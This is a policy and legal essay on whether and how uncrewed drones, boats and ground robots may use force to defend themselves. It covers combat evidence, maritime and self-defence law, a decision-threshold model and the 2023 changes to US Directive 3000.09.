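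In March 2023, on the day a Russian Su-27 fighter struck a Reaper's propeller over the Black Sea and the drone crashed, TWZ reported finding no sign that Reapers carried air-to-air missiles on operations. It also doubted that the missiles would help much in peacetime, since commanders were unlikely to let a Reaper's crew fire first. This is a journalist's prediction, not a published rule, and the public US definition of hostile intent does allow a crew to fire first. But the prediction fits the Black Sea incident, in which the Russian pilot fired nothing. An American crew watching through a narrow camera view would have had to decide whether a fighter flying dangerously close was attacking or showing off.

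A self-protection pod, which was also available for the Reaper by then, avoids that decision because nobody has to judge a pilot's intentions before releasing a flare. The pod monitors every direction for threats and responds with electronic countermeasures and decoys, mainly against missiles launched from the ground.

The ground is also where much of the danger has come from. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counted seven Reapers that the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, shot down in spring 2025. The war between the United States and Iran in 2026 was far costlier, although the Air Force has published no total:

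- at least 16 Reapers downed over Iran by spring, on Task & Purpose's count;
- 24 lost by May, according to a congressional report cited by Stars and Stripes (2026);
- 30 shot down by early July, on the word of the unnamed official in ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026);
- at least 45 lost by August, according to Turan (2026), in *US military loses roughly 25% of Reaper drone fleet in Iran war*, who was relaying a Washington Post report.

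The last figure is about a quarter of the 185 Reapers that the Air Force and Marine Corps had before the war. It includes an unspecified number that crashed after their operators lost the communications link, so not all of the aircraft were shot down.

An air-to-air missile would have been little use to the seven Reapers lost over Yemen, because the Houthis fired from the ground, but the pod might have helped. An aircraft that crashed when its link failed needed a tougher link or better automatic flying, and a missile would have been no use to it. These losses suggest that a service could save more aircraft with measures that involve no decision to shoot than with automatic firing.

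Russia also appears to have fitted an air-to-air missile to a drone. In December 2025 Ukrainian sources published images of an R-60 mounted on a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Ukraine hunts these drones with helicopters and light aircraft, and the missile could force their pilots to keep their distance. Ukrainian specialists said a distant operator would aim and fire it through a camera and radio link. All of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and the presence of a missile doesn't establish whether a person or the drone itself would launch it.

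### Vessels

Ukraine claims the clearest successes. Its Magura boats began as low, fast craft full of explosives that remote operators steered into Russian warships, and Russia began hunting them from the air. On 31 December 2024 Ukraine's military intelligence agency announced that a Magura armed with missiles had shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter near Crimea, and released thermal video. In May 2025 the agency announced that another Magura had destroyed a Su-30 fighter near the Russian port of Novorossiysk, and its chief later raised the claim to two fighters. Russian military bloggers, who had no wish to flatter Ukraine, acknowledged the loss of one, which is better support than most wartime claims get.

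Ukraine says remote operators carried out both. The missile's seeker follows the target's heat after launch, but by Ukraine's account a person had already chosen the aircraft, so the system would count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. The evidence on this point also comes from Ukraine, but Ukraine readily publicises its other advances and had no obvious reason to hide an automatic mode.

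These engagements also differ from the patrol vessel's problem because Russia and Ukraine were at war, so nobody had to infer hostile intent before firing. They show that a small uncrewed vessel can carry a weapon that works against aircraft, but they provide little evidence of whether such a vessel could tell an attacker from a nuisance in peacetime.

The United States is planning something much larger, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (MASC), which the Congressional Research Service describes in *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). The programme began in 2025 as a merger of two earlier ones. The vessels would carry sensors or weapons in standard shipping containers. The main version would hold at least two forty-foot containers and keep up 25 knots for 2,500 nautical miles. According to press accounts quoted in the report, the weapon is expected to be a four-cell launcher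 for missiles such as the Tomahawk, which hits ships and land targets, and the Standard Missile-6, which can also shoot down aircraft.

In its July 2025 request to industry, the Navy describes what it wants in some detail but doesn't ask for a gun, decoys, protection against boarders or any other means of self-defence. Operators would control the vessel from the shore or from another ship, ideally running several vessels from one station. If communications fail, the vessel should "safely continue the mission", but the Navy doesn't explain in the request whether that could include firing a weapon.

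Two officers and a civilian official told Congress in *Department of the Navy Unmanned Systems* (Stefany, Kilby and Smith, 2021) that the Large Unmanned Surface Vessel, one of MASC's two predecessors, would have "a man-in-the-loop for employment of weapons systems". The 2025 request for ship designs neither repeats nor withdraws this commitment. This omission proves little, since the Navy could settle the matter in its weapons programmes or its orders, but the published design requirements don't settle who would decide to fire in defence of a MASC vessel.

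The vessel must classify other craft by itself to obey the international collision regulations, which determine which of two ships gives way. This isn't the beginnings of a self-defence system, because distinguishing a trawler from a tanker doesn't reveal whether the trawler's crew intend to attach a towline. The rules also assume that both captains want to avoid each other, which is in doubt when a boat comes straight at the vessel.

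Congress has made it harder to protect these vessels by putting guards aboard. The Navy's list included, as its lowest priority, living space for eight people for up to 14 days, which could have housed a guard detachment on dangerous passages. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 bars contracts to build the first batch until the Navy certifies that the vessels are purpose-built to run without human support systems. Leaving out bunks, galleys and fresh water saves space and money, but it also leaves the vessels dependent on escorts, distance or their own equipment to keep boarders off.

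### Ground vehicles

A tank under attack from a shoulder-fired rocket has less time to respond than any ship. A rocket fired from 60 metres away at an average of 200 metres a second arrives in 0.3 seconds, roughly the time a person needs to press a button when a light comes on. An anti-tank missile fired from two kilometres away at 250 metres a second arrives in 8 seconds, which is less than the 12 seconds allowed for the link and the operator alone in the patrol vessel example.

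Active protection systems use small radars on the vehicle to detect an incoming rocket or missile, and a computer works out whether it will hit. The system fires only if it predicts a hit, using a burst of metal or a small explosive charge to break up the weapon a short distance from the vehicle. Israel has used one such system, Trophy, on its tanks in combat since 2011.

The crew decides whether to turn the system on, and the system then decides each shot itself. The crew may well keep it off when friendly soldiers are walking beside the vehicle, because fragments can hit them. For a robotic vehicle, someone has to make the same choice remotely, using cameras that may not show a person crouching behind it.

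In 2022 Israel's defence ministry presented a prototype robotic combat vehicle, the M-RCV, equipped with the Iron Fist interception system. The vehicle operates partly by remote control and partly automatically, and a remote operator would not have time to approve each interception. The known evidence of such systems' reliability in combat comes from crewed tanks, however, where the crew can notice a damaged radar or switch the system off.

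Automatic fire by an active protection system is probably the easiest kind of automatic engagement to justify. The system fires only at an object that is about to hit the vehicle, and at very short range. As with fast missiles at sea, there is little chance of mistaking the target for something else. The justification weakens as manufacturers adapt these systems to stop small attack drones, which fly more slowly and share the air with friendly drones and birds. An active protection system also cannot stop soldiers from walking up to a stranded robot and towing it away. A machine gun could, but a human operator or the software would have to decide to shoot people.

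| Platform | Threat | Means of defence | Who decides to fire | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator, Iraq, 2002 | MiG-25 fighter | Stinger missile | Remote crew, almost certainly | Combat: missed, drone lost (CBS News) |
| MQ-9 Reaper, 2017 | Small target drone | Heat-seeking missile | Remote crew, presumably | Test: hit (Molenda) |
| MQ-9 Reaper, 2020 | Target drone imitating a cruise missile | AIM-9X missile | Remote crew | Test: hit (The Aviationist) |
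| MQ-9 Reaper with protection pod | Mainly missiles from the ground | Electronic countermeasures and decoys | No shot to decide | Equipment available by 2023 (TWZ) |
| Russian Geran-2, 2025 | Helicopters and aircraft hunting it | R-60 missile | Remote operator, on Ukrainian accounts | Images from the war, published by Ukraine |
| Magura boat, December 2024 | Mi-8 helicopter | Adapted air-to-air missile | Remote operator, on Ukraine's account | Combat: Ukrainian claim with video |
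| Magura boat, May 2025 | Su-30 fighter | Adapted air-to-air missile | Remote operator, on Ukraine's account | Combat: Ukrainian claim, one loss acknowledged by Russian bloggers |
| US MASC vessel | Not specified | None required; containers may hold missiles | Not stated; control station is off the vessel | Plan (Congressional Research Service) |
| Israeli M-RCV | Anti-tank rockets and missiles | Iron Fist interceptor | Machine, once switched on | Prototype |

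In every reported case of an unmanned aircraft or vessel firing at another aircraft, the available evidence suggests that a person decided to fire. The machine makes the decision only in the last row of the table, where the target is a projectile.

### Self-defence, air combat and protecting others

The same missile can serve different purposes. The Predator's crew used theirs to protect the Predator. The 2020 test represented the defence of others, with the Reaper in a position to stop a cruise missile heading towards something else, probably a base or a city. The 2017 test showed that a Reaper could hit a manoeuvring aircraft, which is useful for self-defence, for defending others and for attack.

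Air combat is different again, because the aircraft goes looking for the enemy. The US Air Force is buying drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, and Defence24's *MQ-9 Reaper retired?* (2026) reports that it will at first use them only for air-to-air missions. A pilotless fighter on such a mission might shoot at an aircraft that poses no danger to it. The right to defend the unit doesn't cover that, so the authority to fire has to come from the mission's orders.

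At sea, a vessel's self-defence can be hard to separate from its defence of other ships. The US Navy wants MASC vessels to sail with carrier groups as well as alone. If a missile came towards the group, a vessel that fired an interceptor might be protecting itself, the carrier, or both, and its computer might not be able to determine which ship the missile would hit. The distinction may not matter much under the US rules on unit self-defence, because a commander may also defend other American forces nearby. It matters more for anyone who wants to allow automatic firing only in a vehicle's own defence, since they would have to define when a vehicle is defending itself.

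Some planners would accept hits on unmanned vessels to protect other ships. Marchant (2026), in *Ships or Munitions?*, describes an argument that ship-sized unmanned vessels could draw the enemy's first volley of missiles away from more valuable crewed ships. A vessel bought for that job would have less need to defend itself, although each missile it shot down would still make the enemy fire another.

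### Whether cheap vehicles are worth defending

One objection to this equipment is that an unmanned vehicle has no crew to protect. If it is cheap enough, its owner can lose it and send another. The Pentagon calls such vehicles "attritable". In The Cipher Brief's *Charting a Path for an Unmanned U.S. Navy Fleet*, Admiral Daryl Caudle, who became head of the Navy in 2025, praises a medium-sized vessel as low-cost and attritable, and dismisses the planned large one as "exquisite" and unaffordable. The Department of the Navy's *Unmanned Campaign Framework* (2021) quotes a Marine Corps commandant's call for "risk-worthy" platforms.

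Marchant separates unmanned vessels that behave like ships from those that behave like munitions, and would send large numbers of the second kind against China. Ukraine's Magura and Sea Baby boats cost less than $300,000 each, and the longer-range American Corsair costs about $1.2 million. An advanced anti-ship missile can cost more than the boat it destroys, so the boat's low price helps protect it, and its small hull is also harder to hit. Low price and small size protect a boat better against missiles than against a helicopter's machine gun, which is cheap to fire. That may be why Ukraine put missiles on some boats.

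The economics can be written down simply. Suppose defensive equipment costs c for each vehicle and lowers the chance of losing a vehicle worth V, over its working life, from p to q. The equipment pays for itself if

(p − q) × V > c.

If defensive equipment costs $1 million and cuts the chance of loss from 50% to 30%, it is worth fitting to any vehicle worth more than $5 million. A Magura or a Corsair is worth far less than that. If the equipment costs $3 million, the vehicle must be worth more than $15 million. These equipment prices and chances of loss are invented, and the formula ignores the equipment's weight, which could have been used for fuel or sensors. But the example shows why one service can sensibly arm one drone and accept the loss of another.

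The Air Force seems to be moving its fleet down towards that line. Military Times' *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest* (2026) reports that it wants to replace the Reaper, which costs $30 million to $50 million, with a Massed Modular Aircraft at about $10 million each, with a goal of 500 in service by 2032. Task & Purpose found official figures for the Reaper as low as $13 million, so even V is uncertain. As the headline of Aviation Week's *The U.S. Air Force Wants Safety Through Numbers For MQ-9 Replacement* suggests, the aircraft would be safer as a fleet, though any one of them could be lost.

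The new aircraft may not stay that cheap. The $10 million covers only the airframe, and sensors and other systems cost extra (Novelly, 2026, *USAF speed up Reaper replacement after heavy losses in Iran*). A surveillance drone needs good sensors, but adding them makes the aircraft more expensive and, as it becomes more useful, harder to treat as disposable.

Price also understates the value of a system that its owner can't replace. The Reaper production line has closed, and the manufacturer would need two to three years to restart it. Retired Brigadier General Houston Cantwell, who oversaw Reaper crews, told Task & Purpose that no other aircraft was ready to take over the Reaper's work. Some members of Congress want to forbid further retirements until a replacement is operational. However, an Air Force official testified that the service could still maintain all 56 of its continuous patrols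 with about 135 aircraft, which suggests the fleet could withstand some losses.

The objection that unmanned vehicles are not worth defending largely fails for those that are large, armed or carry sensitive data. The American Global Hawk that Iran destroyed in 2019 was a surveillance aircraft worth well over $100 million. A vessel may hold recordings and codes whose loss would compromise every other vessel of its type, and encryption reduces that risk without removing it. A MASC vessel with loaded launchers would carry several missiles worth millions of dollars each. The Navy could accept an enemy sinking such a vessel in wartime much more easily than an enemy towing it into port with Tomahawks aboard.

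## Whether force may be used to protect a vehicle with no crew

Herb Lin asked whether the operator of a drone illuminated by a fire-control radar may destroy the radar, as a pilot might. A pilot in the radar's beam can rely on both individual and unit self-defence, because any missile that followed would kill the pilot as well as destroy the aircraft. The drone's operator can rely on unit self-defence at most. Lin thought the answer would depend on the circumstances.

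Whether force may be used to protect a drone depends on several legal points. The drone's status affects what other states may do to it. Its owner's right to respond with force depends on whether an attack on a machine counts as an attack on the state. The operator also needs authority under the rules on defending military units. Even then, the force must be necessary and proportionate, which is harder to show if saving the drone would mean killing a radar crew.

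### Ship, warship or equipment

Under the law of the sea, warships and other government ships on non-commercial service have sovereign immunity, so no other state may board, search or seize them. Diplomats wrote this law with crews in mind. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea doesn't define a ship, but it requires states to put their ships under qualified masters and officers. To count as a warship, a ship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry its national markings, and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline.

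Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, concluded that an unmanned vessel couldn't be a warship under the law at the time. Remote control would stretch the meaning of command, and a vessel with nobody aboard has no crew in the ordinary sense. They weren't sure it was even a ship, since one pollution treaty covers floating craft of any type while the collision regulations cover only craft capable of transport on water.

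Schmitt and Goddard thought this mattered less in peacetime than it seems, because other government ships have nearly the same immunity as warships. A craft that isn't a ship may also be immune simply as state property, which is the American view. The German navy's manual more narrowly extends immunity to unmanned craft controlled from a ship that is itself immune. The patrol vessel in the running example receives its orders from land, so it might not be immune under the German manual.

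In war, however, enemies may attack or capture each other's military craft even if those craft have immunity, and only warships may use force against the enemy at sea. It is therefore doubtful whether an unmanned vessel that isn't a warship may lawfully fight at all.

The United States has dealt with this by changing its doctrine. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), by two authors from the US Naval War College, explains that an unmanned vessel may now be a warship if its commander and disciplined crew control it remotely. The head of the Navy decides which vessels get that status. Any other unmanned craft may fight only as an extension of the warship that launched it. According to Defense One (2023), the Newport Manual, a guide to the law of naval warfare, also accepts that states may commission unmanned warships with a right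 to carry out strikes.

A national handbook can't bind other countries. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by the Beijing research group SCSPI, accuses the Americans of defining disputed terms to suit themselves. Customary law develops partly through claims like the handbook's, but acceptance of this one is still limited. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand all treat unmanned craft as ships or vessels in at least some situations. Britain registered 23 of them in 2021 alone. The five countries are close allies, and the article concludes that there is not yet enough agreement for a rule of customary law.

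Being a ship also brings limits and duties. Under the handbook, in the edition issued by the U.S. Marine Corps, properly flagged unmanned ships have the right of innocent passage, which allows them to cross another country's territorial sea if they do nothing to threaten that country. A ship that gathers intelligence during the crossing loses that protection. The coastal state may then stop it, by force if necessary, though it should first give the ship a chance to explain itself. If the patrol vessel were spying close to shore, the approaching boat might be a coastguard launch entitled to intercept it, and firing on that launch would not be lawful self-defence.

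A ship must also help people in distress. According to Fletcher and colleagues, the American position is that a ship with no crew still has this duty. If the patrol vessel sank the boat and left survivors in the water, the vessel's operators would have to do what they could, which might be little more than calling for rescue.

### When an attack on a machine is an attack on the state

Immunity makes it unlawful to seize or sink the patrol vessel, but does not by itself allow its owner to respond with force. The UN Charter requires an armed attack for such a response. The United States, unlike the International Court of Justice, counts any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

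Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk in June 2019 raised the question of whether shooting down an uncrewed aircraft is an "armed attack". Lieutenant Commander Lucianna Stamper, a US Navy lawyer, made the incident the starting point of an article in the Naval Law Review (2021). The United States said the aircraft was in international airspace, while Iran said it was in Iranian airspace. President Trump reportedly ordered air strikes and then cancelled them, and the United States carried out a cyber operation against Iranian missile systems instead. Seven months later, in a letter to the Security Council defending the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, American diplomats described the shootdown as an "armed attack".

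Claims of self-defence based only on the destruction of property had almost no precedent. Stamper examined a collection of the self-defence letters that states sent to the Security Council between 1945 and 2018. States often cited destroyed property, but always together with a breach of territory, a possible loss of life, or both.

Stamper argues that states may defend a crewed warship on the high seas because it represents the state abroad, and that an unmanned military vessel does the same. Destroying an unmanned vessel is therefore almost certainly a use of force and, in the United States' view, also an armed attack. States that accept the court's higher threshold would have to consider the scale and effects of the attack, but the court has left open the possibility that mining a single military vessel could be enough. Stamper also cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the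 law on cyber operations, whose drafters agreed that a cyber operation causing significant damage to property could be an armed attack even if it hurt nobody. She concludes that destroying an unmanned system can, in some circumstances, give its owner a right of self-defence.

The main weakness of the analogy is that the warships in the earlier cases had sailors aboard. Ashley Deeks and Scott Anderson, two American lawyers whom Stamper cites, thought the American claim was weaker because nobody could have been killed. Michael Schmitt, writing separately from his work with Goddard, doubted that the shootdown was an armed attack on any view except the American one. A UN human rights expert called that label "questionable", and America's traditional allies took no position on the law. Stamper's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the Charter, but few states have endorsed it.

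William Taft, a former State Department legal adviser, argued for a low threshold on the practical ground that states forced to wait for a grave attack would eventually respond with much greater force. Other scholars question whether state practice supports this claim. Unmanned vehicles make the problem worse, because an adversary could destroy one every month without any single attack crossing the court's threshold. The court has not ruled out counting a series of small attacks together.

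If Trumbull is right that unit self-defence is a customary right separate from the one in the Charter, an operator may stop a missile heading for a drone without anyone deciding whether the state has suffered an armed attack. The operator would still have to show that the drone belongs to a unit.

### Whether a drone can be part of a unit

The public text of the standing rules doesn't settle whether force may be used to protect a vehicle with no crew. The natural reading is that a unit includes its equipment. On that reading, a drone squadron consists of people, a control station and aircraft, so an attack on the aircraft is an attack on part of the squadron. The American definition of a hostile act also covers force that impedes a mission, which includes destroying a surveillance drone.

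The case for using force to protect a vessel is stronger if the Navy has designated it as a warship, because it then has a commanding officer and a crew, even though they are elsewhere. A small drone without that status would have to count as equipment of the unit that operates it. The rule that self-defence extends to nearby American forces could also cover either one, so a destroyer might fire to protect an unmanned vessel, or the vessel might fire to protect the destroyer. These are inferences from the rules.

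Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, argued in a 2016 article in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law* that the rules use the language of self-defence for what is really public authority, the power a state gives its forces to use force on its behalf. A person's right to protect human life does not depend on the state, whereas the state can widen or narrow public authority.

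Corn's distinction largely resolves Lin's question. As a private person, the operator cannot claim self-defence because nobody is in danger, but as a member of the armed forces, the operator may protect the drone if the state has authorised it, even if no life is at risk. The government must then decide whether its forces may kill people to save a machine, and how valuable the machine must be. Calling the right "inherent" lets the government avoid that decision, so the operator has to guess when force is allowed.

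### What necessity and proportionality allow

Force is necessary only if no peaceful alternative would reasonably work. There are more alternatives when property is at stake than when lives are, because the owner can protest, demand the vehicle's return or seek payment for it. Stamper suggests an arbitration tribunal for such claims. She finds force easiest to justify when losing the vehicle would make a mission fail or threaten national security by exposing secrets.

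Stamper is stricter about firing first. She thinks a state protecting only an unmanned vehicle should wait until an attack is immediate enough to satisfy a narrow reading of the *Caroline* formula. The standing rules define imminence more loosely, so the operator of an unmanned aircraft who followed Stamper would have to wait longer than the rules require of a pilot, even if the same radar had locked onto both aircraft.

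Stamper argues that proportionality compares the response with what is needed to end the continuing threat, not with the damage already done. Trump made the second comparison when he said that the deaths expected from his cancelled strikes would not be "proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". Stamper is probably right about the law, but many officers seem to share Trump's instinct. In a wargame that she cites, every team of American personnel approved strikes on the attacking country after losing a pilot, and none did after losing only a drone. However, the game tested retaliation, so it doesn't show whether the same officers would have shot down a missile heading for the drone.

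In that situation, Stamper would let an unmanned vehicle use its own weapons against an immediate threat, after warning shots if there is time. She thinks this is very unlikely to be disproportionate, partly because the vehicle may only be destroying a missile. That argument is convincing for missiles, but less so for a boat with six people in it or for the radar in Lin's question, which probably has a crew.

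The operator therefore has the strongest case for using force when a radar is clearly guiding a missile launch against a valuable drone that cannot escape. Destroying the radar would be very hard to justify if its crew were only harassing the drone and the drone could fly away. The public rules don't specify where between these cases the authority to use force begins.

### The drones that China and Iran took

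On 15 December 2016 the Chinese navy took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea, 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The USNS *Bowditch*, a survey ship, had been using it to measure the water's temperature, salinity and sound speed. The Pentagon called the drone a "sovereign immune vessel" and demanded it back. China said it had removed a danger to shipping, and complained about American reconnaissance in what it called its own waters. It returned the drone five days later.

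On Schmitt and Goddard's analysis, the drone was immune whether or not it was a ship, because it belonged to the state and was doing non-commercial work. The German formula would protect it too, since its operators were on a government ship. China's seizure was therefore probably unlawful, but it is much harder to call it an armed attack. The sailors who took the drone fired no weapons, and the United States did not claim to have suffered an armed attack. Stamper assumes that seizing a vehicle should count the same as destroying it, since a captor can study what is inside, but says this needs more research.

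Iran took three Saildrones, small sailing drones with cameras and radar, within a few days in 2022. According to the US Navy, an Iranian support ship began towing one away in the Persian Gulf on 29 August and released it about four hours later, after an American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived. On 1 September an Iranian frigate picked up two more in the Red Sea. It returned them the next day, with two American destroyers nearby, but their cameras were missing. Iran said the drones had endangered shipping. The Navy said the Saildrone taken in August held no sensitive or classified information.

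Towing a surveillance vessel away impedes its mission, so the Iranians arguably committed a hostile act under the American definition. The armed American crews on the scene recovered all three drones without firing. Their restraint doesn't show that they thought shooting would be illegal, because a state can believe it has suffered an armed attack and still decide that force is unnecessary, as Stamper observes about earlier incidents.

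Diplomacy secured the vehicle's return in 2016, and the arrival of crewed warships probably helped in 2022. A Saildrone with a gun that fired automatically at anyone attaching a rope would have shot sailors to protect equipment that its owner got back within a day. The missing cameras show that restraint also has a risk, because a captor can copy or keep the valuable part and return the rest.

Uncertain status also gives a captor an excuse. Fletcher and colleagues point out that a government which doesn't regard unmanned craft as vessels can argue that the law of the sea doesn't protect them. Stamper proposes a non-binding international agreement that would recognise seizure as a possible armed attack, give military craft more protection than private ones and discourage firing first when only a machine is at risk. She cites the code for unplanned encounters at sea that 21 countries, including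 China and the United States, adopted in 2014. China and Iran have unmanned craft of their own to protect, which gives them some reason to agree. But they would also give up a fairly low-risk way to put pressure on the United States.

### Robots that can afford to wait

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin sees the lack of a crew as a reason to trust machines with weapons. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later papers, he argued that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. One of his reasons was that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so a commander can have it hold fire in a doubtful case, even at the risk of losing it.

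This would help the patrol vessel. It could let the boat come within 50 metres, shine a light on it and look for weapons, which a sensible captain would not do with sailors aboard. Many of the Afghans in Gaston's study might have lived if the soldiers could have waited as safely.

But a remote operator is just as safe, so Arkin's point is a reason to take people off the vessel but not to let software make the decision. Waiting also helps only if the machine, or someone watching through it, can use the extra time to tell a fisherman from an attacker. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey has long doubted that machines can make such distinctions reliably. Arkin presented better conduct by robots as a research goal, and supported a moratorium on deploying such weapons until they could achieve it.

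The more serious difficulty is that a self-defence function restores the priority on self-preservation that Arkin was glad to remove from robots. A robot can hold its fire at the risk of being destroyed only if its owner accepts that risk, and an owner who has spent $30 million on a drone may set it to fire early. The advantage Arkin describes therefore depends on settings that a commander can change.

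### Machines that shoot only at machines

In 2006 John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed a different safeguard, under which machines would target other machines and people would make any decision to target people. In his analogy, an autonomous weapon would attack the bow or the arrow but not the archer. Some of the exemptions from senior review in later US policy are similarly limited to materiel targets.

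Canning's rule fits missile defence very well. It also covers an explosive boat with nobody in it, provided the software can tell that the boat is empty. The software could miss a person lying down in the boat.

But most weapons have people near them. The radar in Lin's question is a machine, but a missile that destroys it will probably kill its operators. A gun aimed at a speedboat's engine may hit the driver. Canning's approach treats such deaths as collateral damage, the unintended harm that the law of armed conflict permits within limits. That law applies in war, so in peacetime the gun's owner could not rely on it to excuse the driver's death.

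An adversary could also exploit the rule by putting one sailor on every boat. The gun could then fire only if an operator decided it should, so a crew could tow the unmanned vessel away whenever the link to the operator was down. Whether this military disadvantage is acceptable depends on the value of the vessel compared with the lives of the people in the boat.

### A threshold for firing

A short calculation makes this comparison exact. Let p be the probability that the approaching boat is really attacking. Let F be the cost of a wrongful engagement, which means firing on an innocent boat, and M the cost of being hit. If the vessel fires, it risks an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, it risks pM. Firing has the lower expected cost only when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which gives

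p > F ÷ (F + M).

Suppose that the harm of killing the people in an innocent boat (F) is 100. If the harm of a hit (M) is 300 for a crewed ship, because sailors would die, the ship should fire only when the probability of a real attack exceeds 0.25. If M is 5 for a drone, the drone should fire only when that probability exceeds about 0.95. These values are illustrative, and the thresholds depend only on the ratio between F and M.

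| Situation | F | M | Fire only if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed ship, approaching boat | 100 | 300 | 0.25 |
| Drone, approaching boat | 100 | 5 | 0.95 |
| Drone carrying missiles or secret codes, approaching boat | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Drone, incoming missile | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |

The last row shows why a drone can reasonably fire at a missile on fairly weak evidence. A mistake wastes an interceptor and usually harms nobody, so F is low. Canning's rule keeps F low by limiting what the machine may shoot at. Arkin's argument depends on M being low.

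Under these thresholds, if the only evidence is an alarm from the software in the earlier example, the crewed ship should fire once more than about one boat in 300 is an attacker, while the drone should wait until about one in six is. In the peaceful example, attackers were far rarer than one in 300, and even an alarm that continued after a warning was too unreliable for the crewed ship to act on. In the wartime example, an alarm was reliable enough for both the ship and the drone to act on. The missing crew therefore makes a difference mainly during a crisis, when attackers are more common than in peace but rarer than in war.

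A captain who always fired when the probability of an attack was just above the 0.25 threshold would sink nearly three innocent boats for every attacker. Even if firing had the lower expected loss under the chosen values, a court could still find that the captain had no reasonable belief in an attack.

The formula also assumes that the only bad shot is a mistaken one. The seizures in 2022 show why that is wrong. Nobody doubted that the Iranians were taking the Saildrones, so p was 1, and the formula would have told the drones to fire. But shooting the sailors would have had a cost even though the seizure was real, including their deaths and the risk of a fight with Iran. If K is the cost of firing on a real attacker, the threshold becomes

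p > F ÷ (F + M − K),

and if K is as large as M or larger, no probability is high enough. With M at 5 and K at 10, the drone should never fire. This adds something like proportionality to the calculation, which in its simple form deals only with doubt about the facts.

The answer can reverse when people are nearby. If the drone is screening a crewed ship and the boat could go on to attack that ship, M is much closer to 300 than to 5. Sensitive data also raises M, although encryption can lower it again without firing. The formula also assumes that the gun always stops the attacker and that firing and waiting are the only choices. A less reliable gun raises the threshold, because firing then prevents less harm. Turning away or sounding a warning may do less harm than either firing or waiting, and may also reveal the boat's intent.

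The value of M also depends on what adversaries learn. If they discover that a drone almost never fires at people, each unopposed seizure may encourage the next. If one loss led to nine more, M would rise from 5 to 50 and the threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.67. A navy might use this to justify a lower threshold, but it would have to estimate how many later seizures a shooting would prevent, and there are too few known cases to do that.

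## How United States policy came to exempt the defence of unmanned vehicles

If the US Navy owned the patrol vessel, officials would have decided long before the boat appeared whether its gun could have an automatic mode, under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The policy's main control is the senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. A supervised automatic gun on an unmanned vessel needed this review in 2012, but since January 2023 the exemptions have included such a gun if it defends the vessel and selects only equipment as targets.

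### The 2012 rules

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. In it the Department of Defense exempted semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The department also exempted supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them. Any other autonomous weapon needed both approvals.

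The exemption for defending people suited weapons the military already had. It covered "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle, and it excluded selecting humans as targets. A Phalanx gun firing at a missile seconds away from a destroyer meets these conditions.

A weapon defending a crewed ship also had to be on board that ship. Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that this gave the people on board physical control over the weapon, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so his account is close to first-hand evidence of what the drafters wanted.

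An unmanned vessel has nobody aboard to shut anything down. The Navy could put a gun on one without senior review only if the gun was semi-autonomous and, when communications failed or deteriorated, would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. This made the detect-and-target arrangement a design requirement. The gun could still fire at an approaching boat if the operator had selected it before the link dropped, but otherwise it had to hold fire.

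Under these rules, the Navy could still have put an automatic gun on an unmanned vessel if the three officials had approved it. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone sought or received such approval. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who declined to discuss the review process for "any particular weapon system".

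### The exemption added in 2023

The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article from the Pentagon's news service, reported that the directive's core was unchanged and that the update reflected new technology, a reorganised department and a different security environment. Most of the text supports this, since it keeps the same requirement for "appropriate" human judgement and the two-stage review, but the exemptions changed more.

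| Weapon and purpose | Exempt from senior review in 2012? | Exempt since 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Yes, but on an unmanned platform it must not engage unselected targets if communications fail | Yes, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a base with people in it | Yes, against time-critical or saturation attacks, with humans excluded as targets | Yes, against the same attacks and materiel targets only; the weapon may be somewhere else on a network |
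| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle | Yes, on the same conditions, if the weapon is on board | Yes, against the same attacks and materiel targets only; on board or networked |
| Supervised autonomous weapon defending a deployed unmanned vehicle or vessel | No | Yes, against materiel targets |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force on materiel targets | Yes | Yes |

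The exemption for unmanned vehicles is new. Scharre reads it to mean that the Pentagon can now put a supervised autonomous weapon such as Aegis on an unmanned vehicle "without any special approval".

The exemption for unmanned vehicles is also looser than the one for crewed ships. It omits the phrase about "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks. Scharre calls the omission interesting but doesn't explain it, and the reasons Garamone gives for the update are too general to explain it.

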